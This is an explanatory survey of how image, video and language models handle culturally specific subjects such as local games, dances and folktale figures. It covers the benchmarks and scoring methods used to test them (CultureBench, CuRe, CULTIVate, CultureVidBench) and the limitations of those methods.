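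Ma and colleagues tested figures of speech, not local names. Local names are probably most similar to idioms, whose meanings don't follow from their separate words, and the models consistently had difficulty with idioms. But the sentence about the dragon also names the island, so the model still has something correct to draw once the dragon is gone. If the same repair removes the elephant, the ant and the man, the prompt no longer describes what to draw, unless the language model can supply the rules of Suten.

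### Missing knowledge or knowledge not called up

Even when an instruction rules out the wrong reading of a name, the image model may not know what the right one looks like. Researchers disagree about whether models usually never learned this in training, or learned it but an ordinary prompt doesn't activate it.

*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for the second view. Shi and colleagues built CultureBench, a collection of 7,932 real pictures from 15 language regions, including Arabic, Thai, Polish, Turkish and French-speaking parts of Africa. Each picture has two captions in the local language. One has only a noun, such as "silver milk jug", and the other adds the culture, as in "an Italian architecture". They gave both kinds of caption to two open multilingual models, PEA-Diffusion and AltDiffusion. Two AI judges then classified the culture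 from the generated picture alone, as one of the 15 regions or "unrecognisable". Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

Naming the culture raised accuracy from 21.7% to 35.6% for PEA-Diffusion and from 23.1% to 44.4% for AltDiffusion. Since the extra word doesn't describe what Italian buildings look like, the details must have come from the model. Shi and colleagues then looked for where the model stores them:

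1. They compared the two kinds of prompt layer by layer in the text encoder, measuring how strongly each layer connected the culture word with the noun. The difference peaked at one layer in each model, layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a layer's activity down into many separate units, of which only a few are active at once.
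3. They scored each unit by multiplying how often it was active by how strong its activity was on average. They kept the units that scored high for prompts with a culture word, and dropped those that also scored high for the noun alone.

A few units stood out for each culture, and these differed between cultures. Switching them off or amplifying them greatly changed how often the judges identified the culture.

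| Prompt and intervention | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Noun only | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Culture named | 35.6% | 44.4% |
| Culture named, culture units off | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| Culture named, same number of random units off | 33.0% | 42.5% |
| Noun only, culture units amplified | 33.9% | 30.1% |
| Noun only, small trained module added | 36.6% | 32.7% |

Amplifying the units is better evidence than the trained module that the image model already had the knowledge, because it involves no retraining of that model. Amplification closed almost nine-tenths of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in PEA-Diffusion, but only a third in AltDiffusion. The trained module did better in both models, but it learned from real pictures in CultureBench, so it may have added knowledge as well as activating it. In another test, Shi and colleagues kept the same neutral English prompt and random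 seed while amplifying the units for China, Japan, Italy, Germany or Ukraine in turn, and the pictures took on visibly different styles.

Image quality did not fall on the standard automatic measures, and 50 people with expertise in cultural studies preferred the results to those of the other models. With 100 captions from outside CultureBench, though, amplification raised accuracy only from 15% to 22% in PEA-Diffusion and from 15% to 20% in AltDiffusion, gains small enough that they could partly be luck. The trained module reached 35% and 32%.

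Shi and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and don't claim to have proved what any single unit does. Their experiments are good evidence that these models can draw more national style than they normally show. But someone still has to choose which country's units to amplify, which in effect names the country. Pictures also score better on the test if a judge can assign them to a country, and stereotypes may help with that. For example, a minaret behind every Iranian party would make Iran easier to recognise. Even when the culture was named, the judges failed to identify it in more than half the pictures. Some of those pictures may have shown objects that look much the same everywhere, such as a metal box, but in others the model may have lacked the knowledge to draw the local version.

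### Adding information one step at a time

Rege and colleagues studied names instead of common nouns. They took their 300 items from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, and sorted them into 32 subcategories such as dumplings, hats and spring festivals. These belong to six groups of 50 items: architecture, art, celebrations, fashion, food and people. For each item they wrote prompts with increasing amounts of information:

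- "An image of banku"
- "An image of banku, from Ghana"
- "An image of banku, a type of dumpling"
- "An image of banku, a type of dumpling from Ghana"

The name "banku" alone produced a picture of a bank, and adding Ghana produced a man. Adding both the category and the country produced dumplings that looked much closer to real banku, but a Ghanaian viewer said the picture looked like a generic dumpling. The model had drawn on what it had learned about dumplings, so the result doesn't show that it had learned anything about banku.

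The scoring method uses these changes. If a model has learned that a name refers to a dumpling, the words "a type of dumpling" should make little difference. Let $I_n$ be the pictures from the name alone, $I_{nc}$ those from the name and category, and $I_c$ those from the category alone. A program turns each picture into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The score is

$$\Delta = 0.5 + \text{sim}(I_{nc}, I_c) - \text{sim}(I_n, I_c)$$

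so 0.5 means that the extra words changed nothing, and a higher value means that the model needed them. Pictures of pierogi, the well-known Polish dumplings, had a similarity of 0.83 to pictures of dumplings in general, against 0.49 for banku. If the extra words brought both up to 0.85 (an invented figure), pierogi would score 0.52 and banku 0.86.

This method is useful because it needs no real photographs, which are hard to find for rare items. But it can't detect generic pictures, so a model that drew the same plain dumpling for every dumpling name would get a nearly perfect score.

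To test the scores, Rege and colleagues hired three people from the relevant country for each item and each of three models, for a total of 2,700 surveys. Among other things, people rated how similar the generated picture was to four real photographs. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between those ratings and several automatic measures. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For $\Delta$ and variety, a negative correlation is the desired result.

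| Automatic measure | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to real photographs | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, shown real photographs | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Match with the name, category and country in words | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Change when the prompt adds the category ($\Delta$) | −0.31 | −0.37 | 0.04 |
| Variety among pictures from the four prompts | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.11 |

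The measures that use no photographs come fairly close to those that do, at least for the two newer models. But none is good enough to judge a single picture. No measure had a correlation above 0.28 with people's answers about whether they would find the item in their country.

In the human ratings, general progress in image models also helped little when the prompt contained only a name. In a public contest where people choose the better of two pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. But when people in the survey rated how likely a picture was to show the named item, the newer model averaged 2.53 out of 5 and the older one 2.18.

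### What would count as evidence

Rege and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. For food, the count correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings of whether the model's pictures showed the named item. The correlation was 0.40 for celebrations, 0.34 for fashion and close to zero for art. These results, like the frequency studies of other concepts, seem to support the view that the model lacks the knowledge. But they are also compatible with the view that it has learned what the item looks like without connecting it to the name. For example, a model may have trained on hundreds of pictures of a food whose captions said only "lunch".

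A better test would give the model a hint, such as another spelling, the original script, the country or the category, without describing the missing details. If the correct details then appear, the model must have learned them already. If they appear only after the prompt describes them, the prompt may have supplied them, so the result shows only that the model can follow a description. The test would need to be repeated with several random seeds.

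For Suten, the hint might be "a Javanese finger game for two". If the model repeatedly drew the game's three finger signs and no others, that would be good evidence that it had learned the game. If it drew rock-paper-scissors every time, but drew the right fingers when the prompt listed them, it probably hadn't learned the game. Researchers could also look inside the model for units that respond to both "Suten" and "Gamsit". If switching those units off made the model draw the wrong fingers, that would show it had stored the game under both names.

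It is hard to prove that a model lacks knowledge of a game, because another hint might still produce the right picture. The strongest evidence would come from inspecting the model's training pictures and finding no clear picture of the game. Repeated failure with many hints would be weaker evidence but still useful. In Rege and colleagues' examples from DALL-E 3, more information improved the pictures of a Greek amphora but not those of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot. *CRAFT* describes a case where the available pictures are the limit, because nearly all online images of certain characters from old Russian films and cartoons are copies of the same few low-quality frames.

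The answer may well differ for a national costume and a village game. A model can learn the look of Japanese clothing from thousands of films, advertisements and holiday photographs, even if few of the captions name the garment, and then apply that look when asked for a coat. Shi and colleagues' captions suit this kind of knowledge because they combine a common noun with a national style. A particular costume is harder to draw correctly, since a model may be able to draw "Norwegian folk dress" without having learned how Hardanger's differs from the next valley's.

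For a village game, a model has much less related material to draw on. The game's rules don't follow from the national style, and a model can't work out from ten thousand pictures of Java which finger stands for the ant. Neither experiment covers this case. CultureBench tests whether a picture looks like it comes from a region, and none of the 32 subcategories in CuRe is for games. Every item in CuRe also has at least four photographs on Wikimedia, which is more than many village games have.

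If someone found the units in a model that represent Indonesian content, amplifying them might improve the yard, the houses and the children's clothes, but the picture might still show the children playing rock-paper-scissors instead of the game in the prompt.

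## Games, dances and rituals: why actions are harder to draw than objects

Some games, such as Ampe, a jumping game from Ghana, consist almost entirely of what the players do with their bodies. *Ampe-DB* (Biney and Aboah, 2026) describes a typical exchange in which two players face each other, jump and clap, and each puts one leg forward on landing. Under the rule used in the paper, the result favours one player if the legs match and the other if they differ, though communities play Ampe in different ways.

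Someone who knows drums can identify a drum from almost any photograph of it, but a photograph of one Ampe player doesn't show who won the exchange. A photograph of both players taken half a second too early shows only two children jumping. A still picture of Ampe has to show the landing, with both pairs of legs in view and correctly positioned. Because the players face each other, two left legs end up diagonally opposite, while a left and a right end up toe to toe.

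Photographers probably prefer the jump, which looks more exciting. If so, most pictures captioned "Ampe" show children in mid-air, and a model trained on them will draw the same thing. Such a picture is accurate, but a Ghanaian viewer couldn't tell it from a picture of children jumping for fun.

Games with distinctive equipment are easier to draw. Mahjong tiles identify mahjong at any point in the game, and steel balls on gravel suggest pétanque even when nobody is throwing. Kabaddi, an Indian team game, is in between. A player runs into the other team's half, tries to touch opponents and has to get back on a single breath. A photograph can show the run or the tackle, but not the rule about breathing.

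Biney and Aboah's experiment suggests that the decisive detail is also hard to learn. They recorded 637 exchanges among 15 people and trained programs to identify the combination of legs. A program using the video images scored 0.955 out of 1 on an ordinary test, in which the same players could appear in training and testing, but only 0.418 on pairs of players it hadn't trained on. A program using only the positions of the players' joints scored 0.957 and 0.811. The first program may have partly learned the clothes, bodies and backgrounds of particular pairs instead of their legs. These programs recognise actions rather than draw them, but an image generator also learns from whole pictures, so it could easily reproduce the yard but get the legs wrong.

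Tests of image generators often avoid the difficulty of drawing actions. The Vietnamese prompt set in *SAVIER* (2026) favours things with a clear visual form, and its prompts for performances name the instruments or clothes that identify them to a viewer. A model can do well on such a prompt even if it shows someone holding the right instrument wrongly. *Composing People Together* (2026) similarly criticises tests of pictures with several people for checking that the people are there but not who does what to whom.

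### How CULTIVate scores an activity

CULTIVate, the test set that included the "elephant, ant, man" game, is the main attempt to test activities directly. Malakouti and colleagues had GPT-4o extract activities from Wikipedia and the Cultural Atlas, a reference site on national customs. They sorted the activities into games, dances, greetings, celebrations, concerts, meals, religious practices, weddings and funerals. The resulting 576 prompts all follow the template "A photorealistic photo of {sub-activity} in {country}." The games include kabaddi, mahjong, pétanque, baseball and ayoayo, a Nigerian board game.

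That is an average of 36 prompts per country. Weddings and funerals have one each, and meals and concerts have two each, which leaves about 30 for the other five categories. If Malakouti and colleagues divided these evenly, each country has about six prompts about games.

They gave the prompts to three open models (Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image) and three commercial ones (DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana). The scoring has four steps:

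1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write up to ten short descriptions of what the scene should contain under each of five headings, from setting to spatial layout.
2. GPT-4o merges the lists and removes duplicates and mistakes. This gives a reference list, $D$.
3. A vision model, usually InternVL3, looks at the generated picture and writes its own list of descriptions, $P$.
4. A program measures how similar in meaning each description in one list is to those in the other, and counts two as a match if the similarity is above a threshold $\tau$, set at 0.52 for InternVL3.

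Alignment is the share of the reference list that the picture covers, and hallucination is the share of the picture's own list that matches nothing in the reference list:

$$\text{ALIGN} = \frac{|\{d \in D : \max_{p \in P} \text{sim}(d,p) > \tau\}|}{|D|} \qquad \text{HAL} = \frac{|\{p \in P : \max_{d \in D} \text{sim}(p,d) \le \tau\}|}{|P|}$$

For exaggeration, a language model lists stereotypes that a generator might overdo, such as giant flags. If $f(I,s)$ is an automatic score for how strongly stereotype $s$ appears in picture $I$, and $\bar{f}_{\text{real}}(s)$ is the average for real photographs of the activity, then

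$$\text{EXAG} = \max_s\,[\,f(I,s) - \bar{f}_{\text{real}}(s)\,]$$

The overall score for faithfulness is the plain average of the three, with the two faults turned round so that higher is better:

$$\text{FAITH} = \frac{\text{ALIGN} + (1-\text{HAL}) + (1-\text{EXAG})}{3}$$

Suppose the reference list for kabaddi has ten entries and a picture covers four of them, so alignment is 0.40. The vision model writes eight descriptions of the picture, and three match nothing, so hallucination is 0.375. Giant flags are the most overdone stereotype, scoring 0.62 in the picture and 0.50 in real photographs, so exaggeration is 0.12. Faithfulness is then (0.40 + (1 − 0.375) + (1 − 0.12)) / 3, or about 0.64.

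Suppose that one of the four matches was "player reaching for opponents", and that in a second picture everyone stands still. Alignment falls to 0.30. If "players standing still" matches nothing, hallucination rises to 0.50 and faithfulness drops to 0.56. The picture no longer shows kabaddi, but the score has fallen by less than 0.08. Replacing "dusty ground" with something unexpected would lower the score by the same amount.

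The usable range of scores is also narrower than 0 to 1. A picture that gets nothing right but contains no stereotypes still scores 0.33, because it gets full marks for not exaggerating. The reference lists can include alternatives that exclude each other, such as a village field and an indoor mat. No single picture can show both, so even a perfect one would score below 1.

### Scores by region and activity

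Malakouti and colleagues compared five Global North countries (the United States, Spain, Italy, Germany and France) with eleven in the Global South. Each cell lists the North first, then the South.

| Model | Alignment | Hallucination | Exaggeration | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
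| Qwen-Image | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.61 / 0.57 |

Every model scored higher for the North, by 0.04 or 0.05, which is a larger share of the usable scale than of the full one. Gemini's pictures covered the most expected elements but were also among the most exaggerated, so the model seems to contain more information about each country and also to exaggerate it more.

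The human ratings of faithfulness, which cover only the open models and eleven of the countries, follow the regional pattern less closely. The North averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the South 3.04, but much of that difference comes from the United States, which averaged 3.96. Germany, France and Spain together averaged 3.12, and the seven southern countries averaged 3.08 if each counts equally. Brazil (3.61) and Nigeria (3.53) scored higher than all three European countries. China had some of the best automatic scores but averaged only 2.95 from its own raters. Iran came last with 2.52. Since each country's raters saw only their own country's pictures, some of these differences may reflect how generous the raters were.

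Concerts and meals most often ranked near the top of the activities, and celebrations near the bottom. This makes sense, because a rock concert in Lagos looks much like one in Madrid. CULTIVate, by Malakouti and colleagues, gives examples of how pictures of games go wrong but reports no average for games, so it doesn't establish that they go wrong more often than, say, pictures of greetings.

In one of the dance examples, a mistake in the clothing also removes the action. Gumboot dancing comes from South African miners, who stamp and slap their rubber boots to make the rhythm. A model drew the dancers with Zulu beadwork and furry leggings instead of boots, so the picture can't show them slapping their boots.

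### How far to trust these scores

Language models wrote the reference lists, and they may describe a little-known game no more accurately than the image generator draws it. Malakouti and colleagues had people from seven countries check the entries. These people marked about 90% as correct, from 85% in Iran to 92% in Brazil. Only 26 of 378 annotators reported anything missing.

The first figure is reassuring, though a full list of 50 entries would still contain about five errors. The second is weaker evidence, because people tend to agree with a plausible list, and noticing what is missing takes more effort. An entry can also be correct but nearly useless, such as "players in close proximity", which is true of most games.

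The matching step is a bigger problem for games. "Left leg forward" and "right leg forward" differ by one word and have closely related meanings, so the program would probably count them as a match, even though the difference can decide an exchange in Ampe. Before that step, the vision model would also have to identify which leg was forward.

For the photographs behind the exaggeration score, Malakouti and colleagues collected 20 per prompt from Google and used CLIPScore to choose the best five. They criticise the same measure for rewarding pictures of elephants, so it may have selected the wrong photographs for names that are easy to take literally.

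The faithfulness score tracks human opinion better than the usual alignment scores. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.47, compared with 0.14 for VQAScore, the alignment score that the faithfulness score uses to detect exaggeration. InternVL3 reached 0.20 when simply asked to grade the pictures.

Simply asking GPT-4o for a grade from 1 to 5 did just as well, with a correlation of 0.48. Malakouti and colleagues point out that their method achieves this with a much weaker vision model. But GPT-4o also helped write the reference lists and was used to finalize them, so both results depend on its knowledge. The longer method's advantage is that it lists what is wrong, which a single grade does not. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.58, so neither method had much room to improve.

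### What video adds

A video can show things that a still picture can't, such as the order of steps in a ritual, but it also exposes errors that a still would hide. In Eskista, an Ethiopian dance, the dancers shake their shoulders rapidly. A still of someone in the right clothes, with one shoulder slightly forward, could pass for Eskista, but a video would look wrong if the shoulders didn't shake.

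*CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video models on 1,000 prompts from 12 countries. The prompts cover material culture (272), social practices and performances (386), and rituals and ceremonies (342). Three people from each country rated the videos for a sample of 168 prompts. The table gives their average ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Cultural element correct | Action matches prompt | Visual quality |
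|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.766 | 0.730 | 0.781 |
| HappyHorse 1.0 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.769 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.485 | 0.489 | 0.644 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.607 |
| Cosmos Predict 2.5 | 0.403 | 0.466 | 0.491 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.359 | 0.408 | 0.638 |

The first three models are commercial and the rest are open. The choice of model matters a lot, since Veo's score for the cultural element is more than twice LTX's.

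Han and colleagues found that material culture was generally easier for video models to depict than practices and rituals. This comparison is fairer than most because the material culture prompts also include an action, such as a vendor cutting cheese. But the cultural score they compared also averages in ratings for sound and for written text in the video. They rated sound only where they expected it to matter, as in dances, concerts, weddings and religious practices. All three commercial models did worse on sound than on the cultural element itself, so sound probably accounts for some of the gap.

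In one video, a Russian woman was supposed to put pelmeni, which are small round dumplings, on a plate. The dumplings came out large and crescent-shaped, and raters gave them 2.3 out of 5, but they gave the action a 5. Models can therefore get an object wrong and still get the action right when people everywhere perform that action. They have trouble when the movement itself is the tradition. No model did well on Eskista, and most produced a generic Ethiopian dance. All of them also struggled with the Ethiopian way of making the sign of the cross, in which the fingers are pinched together.

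The board game in Han and colleagues' examples was shogi, often called Japanese chess, which uses flat, pointed pieces marked with written characters. The prompt was "Two players move pieces on a shogi board at a table in Japan". HunyuanVideo produced something like Western chess, while HappyHorse produced shogi with incorrect writing. Both showed people moving pieces on a board, so they got the general action right. The prompt didn't require a legal move, and nobody checked for one.

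In a Chinese wedding tea ceremony, the couple should kneel before the parents and serve them tea. HappyHorse showed this correctly, and Veo and Kling came close. The four open models got steps wrong and added details such as Western wedding clothes. The test does little to check the order of steps, because the videos last only five or six seconds and Han and colleagues split each ritual into shorter activities before writing the prompts. A model could therefore get every activity right and still put them in the wrong order when showing the whole ritual.

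More detailed prompts seem to help with places more than with movements. For *When Cultures Move*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 prompts that combine a person, an action and a landmark from Chinese, American or Romanian culture, sometimes mixing cultures. Language models then added detail about each part, and an open video model, CogVideoX-5B, made the videos. With the best method, the CLIP-based score for the location rose by 12.7% compared with the original prompts, while the score for the action stayed about the same.

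Scores from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more positive. The location score rose from 2.86 to 4.43 out of 5, and the action score also improved significantly. But the judge received only the middle frame of each video. One of the dances was the moonwalk, in which the dancer slides backwards while seeming to walk forwards. A single frame of it shows a person standing with one heel raised. The judge could perhaps recognise the pose, but it couldn't detect which way the dancer was moving. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no people rated the videos.

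### Thirty-six videos of nine dances

In late 2025, reporters from two California newsrooms, The Markup and CalMatters, used Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3 to each generate one video of each of nine dances. They also consulted people who knew the dances. According to The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026), 35 of the 36 videos showed somebody dancing, but none showed the dance in the prompt.

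One was the bird dance of the Cahuilla, a Native American people of Southern California. It accompanies songs about the creation of the world and the people's migration to their present home. Emily Clarke, a tribal member who has danced it since she was seven, judged the results for The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026). She said the songs and movements were "completely off" and the regalia was similar only in having skirts with ribbons, a detail the reporters had included in their prompt by asking for a "colorful ribbon skirt".

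Nadia Arambula, who teaches the folk dance of Jalisco in Mexico, found that the footwork, posture and skirt movement, which make the style recognisable, were all wrong. She also said she had to stop and look for some of the visual glitches, and might have missed them while scrolling.

The list also included the Macarena and the chicken dance. Rare training data can explain a bad picture of a bird dance, but it can't easily explain a bad picture of the Macarena, which millions of people have danced at weddings, often on camera. Evidently, even a famous dance is hard to draw when it is defined by a fixed sequence of arm movements. The models may have learned to associate "Macarena" with the cheerful people on a dance floor who appear in nearly every video with that name, without learning the order of the movements.

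The test was small. One reviewer usually decided whether a video passed, and the reporters adapted their prompts to Sora's guide and used them for all four models. For some of the pop dances, they also had to remove helpful details, such as the singer's name, because of Sora's filters. Newer versions may do better, and Kling 3.0 is already among the stronger models in CultureVidBench. But zero out of 36 is a clear result for the systems of late 2025, and the models that Han and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed at Eskista.

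### Does knowing the rules help?

Language models contain a fair amount of information about traditional games, at least in words. *Let's Play Across Cultures* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents about 33,000 multiple-choice questions on 84 traditional sports from 11 countries. Some cover history or rules, and others describe a situation in a game and ask for the best move. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

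GPT-4o answered 66% of the text questions correctly when asked directly and 75% when prompted to reason step by step. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, got 62% and 69%. On questions about pictures, the best of four small open vision models, InstructBLIP, got 39% and 49%. Singh and colleagues used different models for the text and picture questions, so the gap doesn't prove that pictures of games are harder than words about them. All of these models are now old, and current ones would presumably score higher.

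Choosing the right answer from four is easier than describing a game from scratch. A game's rules may also describe little that is visible. In Suten, for example, the elephant beats the man. A model could reproduce this rule correctly without having learned that the thumb represents the elephant. To draw the game, it needs information about how players hold their hands, a kind of detail that people learn by watching and written rules often leave out.

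A language model that has all this information could choose the best moment and describe it, for example as "two children land facing each other, both with the left leg forward". The image model would then have to follow that description, and two tests suggest that detailed descriptions help little. When The Markup's reporters gave the video models step-by-step instructions for the dances, the results were no more accurate than with simple prompts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one of the language models was assigned to describe the action, but the CLIP score for the action hardly changed.

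Both results come from video, where a model has to get a whole sequence right. A still picture needs only one pose, so a good description may help more with pictures. It should help most with games like Suten, where the pose is simple and the main obstacle is the name, and less with Ampe, where the model has to match four legs to the right players.

Ampe would be a good test of this. A researcher could use an image model to generate 25 pictures of each of the four leg combinations, each with a different random seed, and have people name the combination in every picture without seeing the prompt. If the instruction has no effect, their answers will match the prompt about a quarter of the time. A match rate well above that would mean the model can apply the rule when the prompt states it.

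If the model fails, words may be the wrong way to give it the information. Biney and Aboah's joint positions held up much better with new players than the video images did. *Composing People Together* takes a related approach to drawing and generates people's poses along with the picture. A pose fixes which leg is in front before the model draws anyone's clothes. Somebody who knows the game would still have to supply the right pose or check it.

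## Folktales and legendary beings: subjects that no photograph can settle

Baba Yaga is the witch of Russian folktales who lives in a forest hut on hen's legs. People know what she looks like only from words and invented pictures, so no photograph can settle an argument about her. A photograph can settle an argument about Ampe, however, by showing which legs the players put forward.

Yadav and colleagues describe the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of signs into those that resemble a thing, those that are causally connected to it and those that depend on convention. A photograph of a game is causally connected to the players, since the light that reached the camera came from them. A picture of Baba Yaga has no such connection to anyone, and viewers recognise her by convention, from the hut, the mortar she flies in and the pestle she steers with.

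These conventions vary by teller and district. Baba Yaga tries to eat the hero in some tales and helps him in others. Anansi, the trickster of Akan stories from Ghana, can be a spider, a man or a bit of both. A literal reading may therefore do no harm. A plain spider is one of the accepted ways to draw Anansi, even though a real elephant is a mistake in a picture of Suten.

Where a tale doesn't describe a being's nose or dress, an image model fills in its defaults. Its training pictures may include film stills, game art and fan drawings as well as statues and old book illustrations. If a being has appeared in a popular film, copies of the film's design could easily outnumber everything local artists have made, and fans tend to put the character's name in the caption. This is a reasonable guess about the data, which hasn't been measured here. A being known in only three valleys may have no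 captioned pictures at all.

### Recognisable parts, wrong figure

One direct test of mythical figures used three older models, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Researchers chose 752 cultural items in nine categories from 30 countries and generated about 50 pictures of each item with each model. Trained raters compared a sample of the generated pictures with 50 authentic pictures of the same item. On a scale from 1 to 5, mythical figures averaged 2.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.2 for version 2.1 and 2.6 for DALL-E 2, while the average for all categories was about 3.0. Games scored just as low as mythical figures.

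The prompts had the form "photograph of [name], mythical figure", but no such photograph can exist. The authentic pictures must have shown things such as statues, paintings and costumes. A low score means that a generated figure didn't look like those 50 pictures, which is weaker evidence of a mistake than it would be for a loaf of bread. When the prompt included neither a figure's name nor a country, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tended to draw beings like the ones it drew for English-speaking countries.

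Two papers describe the errors in more detail for Russian subjects. According to *CRAFT*, models including DALL-E 3, Midjourney 5.2 and SDXL often failed on simple prompts for things that nearly everyone in the post-Soviet states knows. The pictures usually had some recognisable Russian elements but didn't show the right subject. In *RusCode*, Vasilev, Agafonova and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern from a set of 1,250 prompts. They add that large, popular models distort a Russian subject or draw an international version of it, rather than replacing it with another culture's equivalent.

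For Baba Yaga, an error of this kind might be an old woman in a flowered headscarf, riding a broom past a carved wooden cottage among birch trees. A viewer would recognise a witch and a Russian setting. But the cottage stands on the ground instead of on chicken legs, and the mortar she flies in is missing, so the picture could show any witch in Russia. Legendary beings may be especially open to this error because so many resemble an internationally famous figure, such as the witch, the dragon or the mermaid.

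This diagnosis comes mostly from other subjects, since "Folklore, fairy tales and legends" is one of 125 subcategories in *RusCode* and has ten prompts. Many of the other prompts have a right answer. Leopold the Cat, for instance, comes from a Soviet cartoon, so anyone can check a model's picture of him against any frame of it. *RusCode* pairs every prompt with a reference image, but for a figure from a folktale that image can be only one artist's version.

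The two papers also share several authors, some of whom helped build Kandinsky 3.1, one of the models in the *RusCode* test. However, the test's 48 raters didn't see which model had made which picture. They clearly preferred the two Russian models, Kandinsky 3.1 and YandexART 2, to Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3. The Russian models had the lowest CLIPScores of the four, though the differences were small. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the raters' preference to Russian training pictures. Kandinsky's developers have described theirs, and YandexART's developers presumably used some too.

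### One plot for 236 countries

Someone who asks a chatbot for an illustrated Norwegian legend may get both the story and the pictures from AI models, so any mistake in the story can carry over into the pictures.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, studied stories written by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. In January 2025 they gave it the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", then repeated the prompt with 235 other nationalities. They generated 50 stories for each nationality, 11,800 in all. They included "potential" because in earlier tests without it, the model had often summarised existing novels. They counted words across all the stories, read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli ones closely, and sampled stories from many other countries.

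Most of the stories had the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town or village, finds that the community has lost touch with its traditions or faces some other mild threat, and puts things right by organising people, often with a festival. National symbols decorated this plot, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Palestine and Israel. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 had the title "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the American titles began with "The Last Train".

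European stories often added spirits or other supernatural elements, while the American ones had none. In the Norwegian stories, a forest guardian usually warned the heroine. These stories differ greatly from Norway's best-known folktales, whose hero is Askeladden, the "Ash Lad".

| | Typical generated Norwegian story | Askeladden tale |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | A young woman lives in or comes home to a village | A young man leaves his oppressive family |
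| Problem | People and nature are out of balance | Opponents stand in his way |
| Solution | She organises the village or comes to terms with herself | He beats them with simple tricks and cunning |
| Ending | The village becomes a model of unity, courage or green living | He wins the princess and half the kingdom |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompt asked for a Norwegian story, not a folktale. A model that could summarise novels could probably retell an Askeladden tale if asked for it by name. The experiment used one model and one prompt, and Rettberg and Wigers ask whether the prompt's wording caused some of the sameness. Newer and larger models may vary their plots more. People can be repetitive too. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* count of 424 Hallmark films, in which 40% of the heroines return to the small town where they grew up.

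Still, the result shows the risk of letting the model choose the tale. An illustration of the forest guardian could match its text exactly yet correspond to nothing in Norwegian tradition. Some of the details are also doubtful. Freya, a common name for the heroines, is rare in Norway today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords.

Better cultural detail doesn't necessarily change a story's plot. *Kahani* (Hamna, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for making illustrated Indian stories, in which GPT-4 Turbo works out the cultural context before writing the text and image prompts. In interviews, 18 people from different parts of India each compared two of the tool's stories with versions from ChatGPT-4 and DALL-E 3. The tool did as well or better in 27 of the 36 comparisons, and people praised its clothing, landmarks and local activities. But it divides every story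 into the same four scenes, ending "on an uplifting note", and one example image prompt, for a story set in a Himalayan hill town, specifies "Pixar style". Many folktales don't end happily, and a ghost story from the same hills would lose much of its effect in that style.

### A Tibetan picture book in two versions

*Can AI See the Unseen?* (2025) follows a story from a language model to finished pictures and compares them with hand-drawn ones. Six language models each wrote 20 children's stories about Tibetan culture. Three experts in Tibetan studies then reviewed the terms in the stories that didn't fit neatly into the categories of a reference collection. One was a "Digital Guardian Spirit", a legendary being that a language model had invented. The experts agreed that it had no basis in Tibetan culture or religion, but a child reading the story would have had no way of knowing that.

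The researchers chose ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, for the rest of the experiment, which went as follows:

1. ERNIE wrote a story about Drolma, a girl who helps her mother make a *bangdian*, a striped apron, for a festival. The story centres on the dyeing.
2. ERNIE generated 20 candidates for each of seven scenes and three character portraits. Three researchers rejected about two-thirds of them, keeping only pictures that all three accepted for their match with the story, cultural recognisability, technical quality and style.
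3. Human artists drew the same scenes and characters from the same text and prompts.
4. 38 university students and teachers looked at the pictures while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They compared the two versions for general appeal and for cultural detail, and guessed which one was AI-generated.

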